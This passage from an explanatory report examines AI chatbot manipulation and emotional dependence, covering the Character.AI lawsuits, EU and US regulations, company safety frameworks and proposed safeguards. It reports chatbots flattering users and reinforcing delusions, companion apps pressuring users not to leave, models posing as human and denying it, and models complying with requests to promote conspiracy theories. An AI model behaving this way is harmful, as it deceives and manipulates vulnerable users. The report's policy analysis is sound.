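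OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 840,000 people at the current 1.2 billion users. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a service this large would have many users with psychosis even if it never harmed anyone. The estimate shows how many people could be at risk if a chatbot responds badly, not how many ChatGPT has made ill.

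A sycophantic model could plausibly make a delusion worse by agreeing with it. If someone believes strangers are sending them coded messages, friends and family will usually question the belief, while a chatbot that has learned to agree may help interpret the messages. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more certain they were right in ordinary quarrels, but they didn't study people with delusions. In an individual case, the transcript can show whether the chatbot agreed, but not how ill the person would have become without the chatbot.

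### The lawsuits against Character.AI

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide. His mother alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI character, saw it as a romantic partner and withdrew from his offline life. Other families have also sued, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

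These are allegations. Chat records could show how long a teenager spent with a character and what it wrote to him, but a court would also have to decide whether the conversations contributed to his death. Teenagers who are already in distress may be the most likely to seek out a companion that is always available. This makes the cause difficult to establish from a single case, though it doesn't excuse a company whose product responds to them badly.

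NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with one family, which means a court did not decide who was right. OpenAI faces similar claims about ChatGPT, and a California court is handling a group of them together, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they alleged that the company had marketed its product as harmless entertainment despite knowing of serious risks, in a notice that reserved the states' right to object to a sale.

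The bankruptcy doesn't settle whether the product harmed anyone. Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company faced lawsuits and also had serious trouble making money. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, possible legal liabilities and attention from regulators. The business failed even though it still had more than 20 million monthly users when it filed.

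## Measures against manipulation and dependence

A court can make a company pay after its chatbot hurts someone, but most safeguards aim to prevent the harm. In 2023 Burtell and Woodside considered banning persuasive AI, making it identify itself, making it truthful, and providing legal remedies. They concluded that none of these would be completely effective, and warned that restricting only companies might shift persuasive power to governments and criminals. The table shows the main laws and proposals as of December 2026.

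| Measure | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 (EU) | No manipulation that causes significant harm | In effect since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | Tell people they are talking to an AI | In effect since August 2026 |
| Companion law (New York) | Crisis protocols and regular reminders | In effect since November 2025 |
| SB 243 (California) | Crisis protocols, and break reminders for minors | In effect since January 2026 |
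| S9051B (New York) | No "unsafe" companion features for minors | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| KIDS Act (EU) | No features likely to make minors emotionally dependent | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act (EU) | No manipulative interfaces for consumers | Proposed in November 2026 |

### Telling people that it is an AI

Under Article 50, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that one prominent notice before the first message will usually be enough. Disclosing it only in the terms and conditions or calling the chatbot an "assistant" is not sufficient. Companies can leave out the notice only when users will almost certainly realize they are interacting with an AI, as with a coding tool for professional developers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,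 according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

Companion apps will probably have to repeat the notice that they are AI, because their users may become attached. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. The three models that Gressel and colleagues told to pose as human never disclosed this when asked.

A narrower California law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. SB 243 later required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for human.

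The European rule doesn't apply when a person properly reviews AI-written messages and sends them as their own. A campaign volunteer could therefore review and send a chatbot's arguments without saying that AI wrote them, and voters would still get the dense, well-informed replies that persuaded people in the experiments. Scammers are unlikely to obey the rule.

When companies do comply, the notice keeps people from being deceived about whether they are talking to an AI, which is valuable in itself. It may also make them feel slightly less close to the AI. But labeling political messages didn't make the messages less persuasive, and in Tomaino's experiments people argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI. A notice can do even less about dependence on companion apps, because their users already know they are talking to an AI.

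It might help more to tell people whose interests a chatbot serves. Burtell and Woodside imagine someone asking an AI romantic partner what to have for dinner and getting the name of a restaurant that paid for the mention. That person already knows the partner is an AI but would probably like to know about the payment. The European guidelines partly require this, since an AI agent that deals with others on someone's behalf must disclose whom it represents. However, in the book-shopping experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the chatbot's influence so little that the drop could have been due to chance.

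### Banning manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some manipulation outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission lists four conditions in its guidelines on the ban, all of which must hold:

- Someone puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
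- The techniques aim to distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behavior and the harm.

A companion app that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" arguably meets the second condition. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, this reply kept people in the chat for 26 seconds longer than an ordinary goodbye. Half a minute isn't significant harm, so a single reply like this is very unlikely to break the law. A regulator would need evidence that months of such replies were likely to make people lose sleep or friends, for example. The guidelines say that psychological harm can build up over time but is difficult to measure.

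The ban can apply even if nobody planned the manipulation. The guidelines cover techniques that a model learns from its training data or from training on human feedback, which is how a chatbot might learn to discourage users from leaving when they say goodbye. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent significant harm.

Regulators also don't have to wait for harm to happen. They can judge a technique by its likely effect on an average member of the group it targets. Randomized experiments suit this well because they can measure a technique's average effect even when nobody can tell what it did to one user. But they tend to find small effects. A rise in loneliness as slight as the one in the French trial would be hard to call significant for any one person, though the number of people affected also counts.

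*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the ban's threshold as high and parts of it as highly subjective. The Commission wants the ban interpreted narrowly because the fines are so large. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) adds that the EU has not classed chatbots as "high-risk", a category that comes with further duties.

Ordinary persuasion remains legal, including transparent emotional appeals that give accurate information. The ban therefore doesn't cover giving people a lot of facts, the method that worked best in the experiments on attitudes.

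False facts are a harder case. The guidelines suggest that a chatbot's accidental errors may not count as deception if the company warns users, adds safeguards and keeps the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. A campaign's chatbot might not qualify. Even then, a regulator would have to show significant harm, and it is unclear whether changing a voter's mind with one wrong number would count.

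The proposed Digital Fairness Act would set a lower threshold. It would prohibit businesses from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). That wording doesn't mention significant harm, so it would be a much better fit for the clingy goodbyes and for the chatbot that talked down the books it wasn't promoting. The Commission could also add newly discovered tactics to a blacklist without waiting for another law. The act would cover traders dealing with consumers, which presumably excludes political campaigns. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it, and it wouldn't apply until a year after entering into force.

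### Reminders and crisis protocols

California's SB 243 requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours of continuous use that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's 2025 law also requires a crisis protocol, and chatbots must tell every user that they aren't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

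Most people will never see a three-hour reminder. Someone who chats for an hour every evening spends seven hours a week with the app without getting one, while someone who chats for three and a half hours in one day does get one. Participants in the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to their AI for only five to ten minutes a day, and some still came to miss it.

None of the weeks-long trials tested reminders. Reminding users that the AI is not human seems unlikely to do much, since they already know this. There is slightly more evidence for advising them to take a break, because people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely. But those people had agreed to stop for a study, and anyone can dismiss a reminder in a second. A company could test whether reminders help by randomly varying how often they appear and then asking users about their sleep and social lives.

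Crisis protocols are harder to test, because researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that lacks one. But they can check whether a chatbot responds properly to simulated users. From July 2027, California companies must also report how many crisis referrals they made. A high number could mean that the protocol works well or that many users are in trouble.

### New York's ban on "unsafe" features

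From January 1, New York's S9051B will ban a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for anyone under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that chatbots may not pretend to be human, encourage self-harm or have lewd conversations with children. The banned features also include some involving simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use of something a child confided the day before, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026).

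New York's law covers more than products sold as companions, and it exempts customer service chatbots only if they can't talk about anything else. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The restrictions also apply to every user whose age the company hasn't checked, so an adult who refuses to prove their age will get the children's version. Companies must offer at least one age check that doesn't require a government ID, and they must delete the age data afterwards.

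The evidence for restricting flattery is better than the evidence for restricting memory. Flattery made people less willing to apologize after a quarrel, while memory made little difference to how much people in the UK trial liked the AI. Both studies were of adults, though, and teenagers may react differently.

Brinsa reports that the sponsor's memo on the bill describes chatbots that simulate sadness to make young users feel guilty about leaving. A rule aimed only at simulated emotion would not cover the reply that held people longest in De Freitas's experiment, "I want to say one more thing", because it expresses no emotion.

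The restrictions may also have a downside. Folk and colleagues found that a supportive reply can make people feel better even if they think a chatbot wrote it. If companies respond to the law by making their chatbots cold, a teenager with nobody else awake to talk to could lose some of that benefit.

### Testing for dependence

The proposed EU KIDS Act would bar chatbots from simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The proposal also covers general assistants. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) asks how a company could test for a harm that may only emerge over time.

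The UK trial suggests how large and how long a test would need to be. For every 23 people who had a warm AI instead of a cold one, about one more came to like the AI less but feel sadder about leaving it. By a standard calculation, a company would need about 1,500 people in each group, using the chatbot for a month, to reliably detect a difference that size. A large company could do that before a release, but a small one might not be able to. Testing minors would be harder to justify, since half of them would get the version that researchers suspect of causing dependence.

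A law that California's governor signed in September 2026 will require chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit, Levy reports. Auditors could ask for evidence like the UK trial's, but they might do little more than check paperwork. States can also act under existing consumer protection laws, as eight did in October when they sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

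### Companies' own rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, originally included persuasion among the abilities to test before a release. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025 because it wanted the framework to focus on severe harm, such as the deaths of thousands of people. It planned to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, investigations of misuse and limits on political campaigning.

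Later evidence partly supports this decision. Most of AI's effect on opinions faded within months, and few voters have long conversations with campaign chatbots. A framework for catastrophes may be the wrong place to address a harm that is small for each person but affects millions. But without the category, a worrying result on a persuasion test no longer triggers stronger safeguards under the framework.

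Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. Measuring how close a model is to this threshold is difficult. Counting manipulative tactics isn't enough, because Akbulut and colleagues found that using them more often didn't consistently change more minds.

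Anthropic wrote in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that highly persuasive AI was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. It has since addressed the subject in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude. There, Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and treats any influence Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is.

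These documents are a poor guide to what a model will do when someone tells it to mislead people, and a buyer or regulator would learn more from the experiment on conspiracy theories. In that experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, although OpenAI had dropped its persuasion category. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 usually complied. Google and Anthropic did not necessarily break their own rules, because the researchers had given the models permission to invent evidence and Google's threshold covers much graver harm.

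Companies have also begun to test for emotional reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. An updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 97% of difficult test conversations about reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the guidelines and the test, so the score shows that training changed the model's replies. It would take a trial to find out whether users then became less dependent.

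### Limits on claims, length and speed

Requiring accuracy is the most promising option from the persuasion experiments, because few other measures separate harmful persuasion from useful persuasion as well. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly any worse at debunking them.

A developer could go further and have a second model check each claim before the chatbot sends it. Any such checker would make mistakes, and they would add up. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of true claims (an invented rate). In a conversation with 37 claims, the average for AI at full speed in the contests with human persuaders, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is

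1 − 0.98^37 ≈ 53%.

A checker also can't catch someone who misleads people with true but one-sided facts, though consumer law can in principle. The European Commission notes that, according to the EU's top court, even accurate information may be misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages is a less targeted option. An AI slowed to the coached debaters' pace was still as persuasive as they were, and it could talk to thousands of people at once. Participants also said they learned less from it and that it seemed more human. A speed limit could therefore make undisclosed AI harder to spot and undermine a disclosure rule.

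The same limit would hinder useful conversations. At about 55 words every 92 seconds, an answer of the AI's normal length in the contest, 294 words, would take about eight minutes to arrive. A patient who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together shouldn't have to wait that long, and a public health service would be less able to persuade smokers to quit. Lawmakers could apply the limit only to chatbots run by political campaigns, but far more voters put their questions to general assistants.

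### Rewarding something other than time

A developer could also stop training chatbots to keep people talking. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a romantic chatbot first developed at Microsoft in Asia, whose designers explicitly optimized it for the number of turns in a session. According to the company's own research, Xiaoice's sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text conversations between people.

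Developers could ask people to rate a chatbot after a month instead of after one conversation. The warm versions in the UK trial lost most of their lead in engagement, so training on the later ratings would have rewarded warmth only about a third as much. But such feedback is slow and expensive to collect, and it would miss people who quit in the first week unless the company followed up with them.

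A company that adopts these measures alone may lose users to a rival that flatters them. The commercial cost could be smaller than it looks, at least for letting users say goodbye without pressure, since people said they were more likely to quit an app that pressured them to stay.

Outsiders can easily test how a company's models behave, even though they usually can't see what the models are trained to do. De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 simulated conversations per app, and a regulator could repeat that test after every update. If an app used no emotional tactics in 200 goodbyes, its true rate of using them would very probably be below 1.5%. However, the simulated users exchanged only a few messages with the app before leaving, and a companion may respond differently when someone says goodbye after a year.
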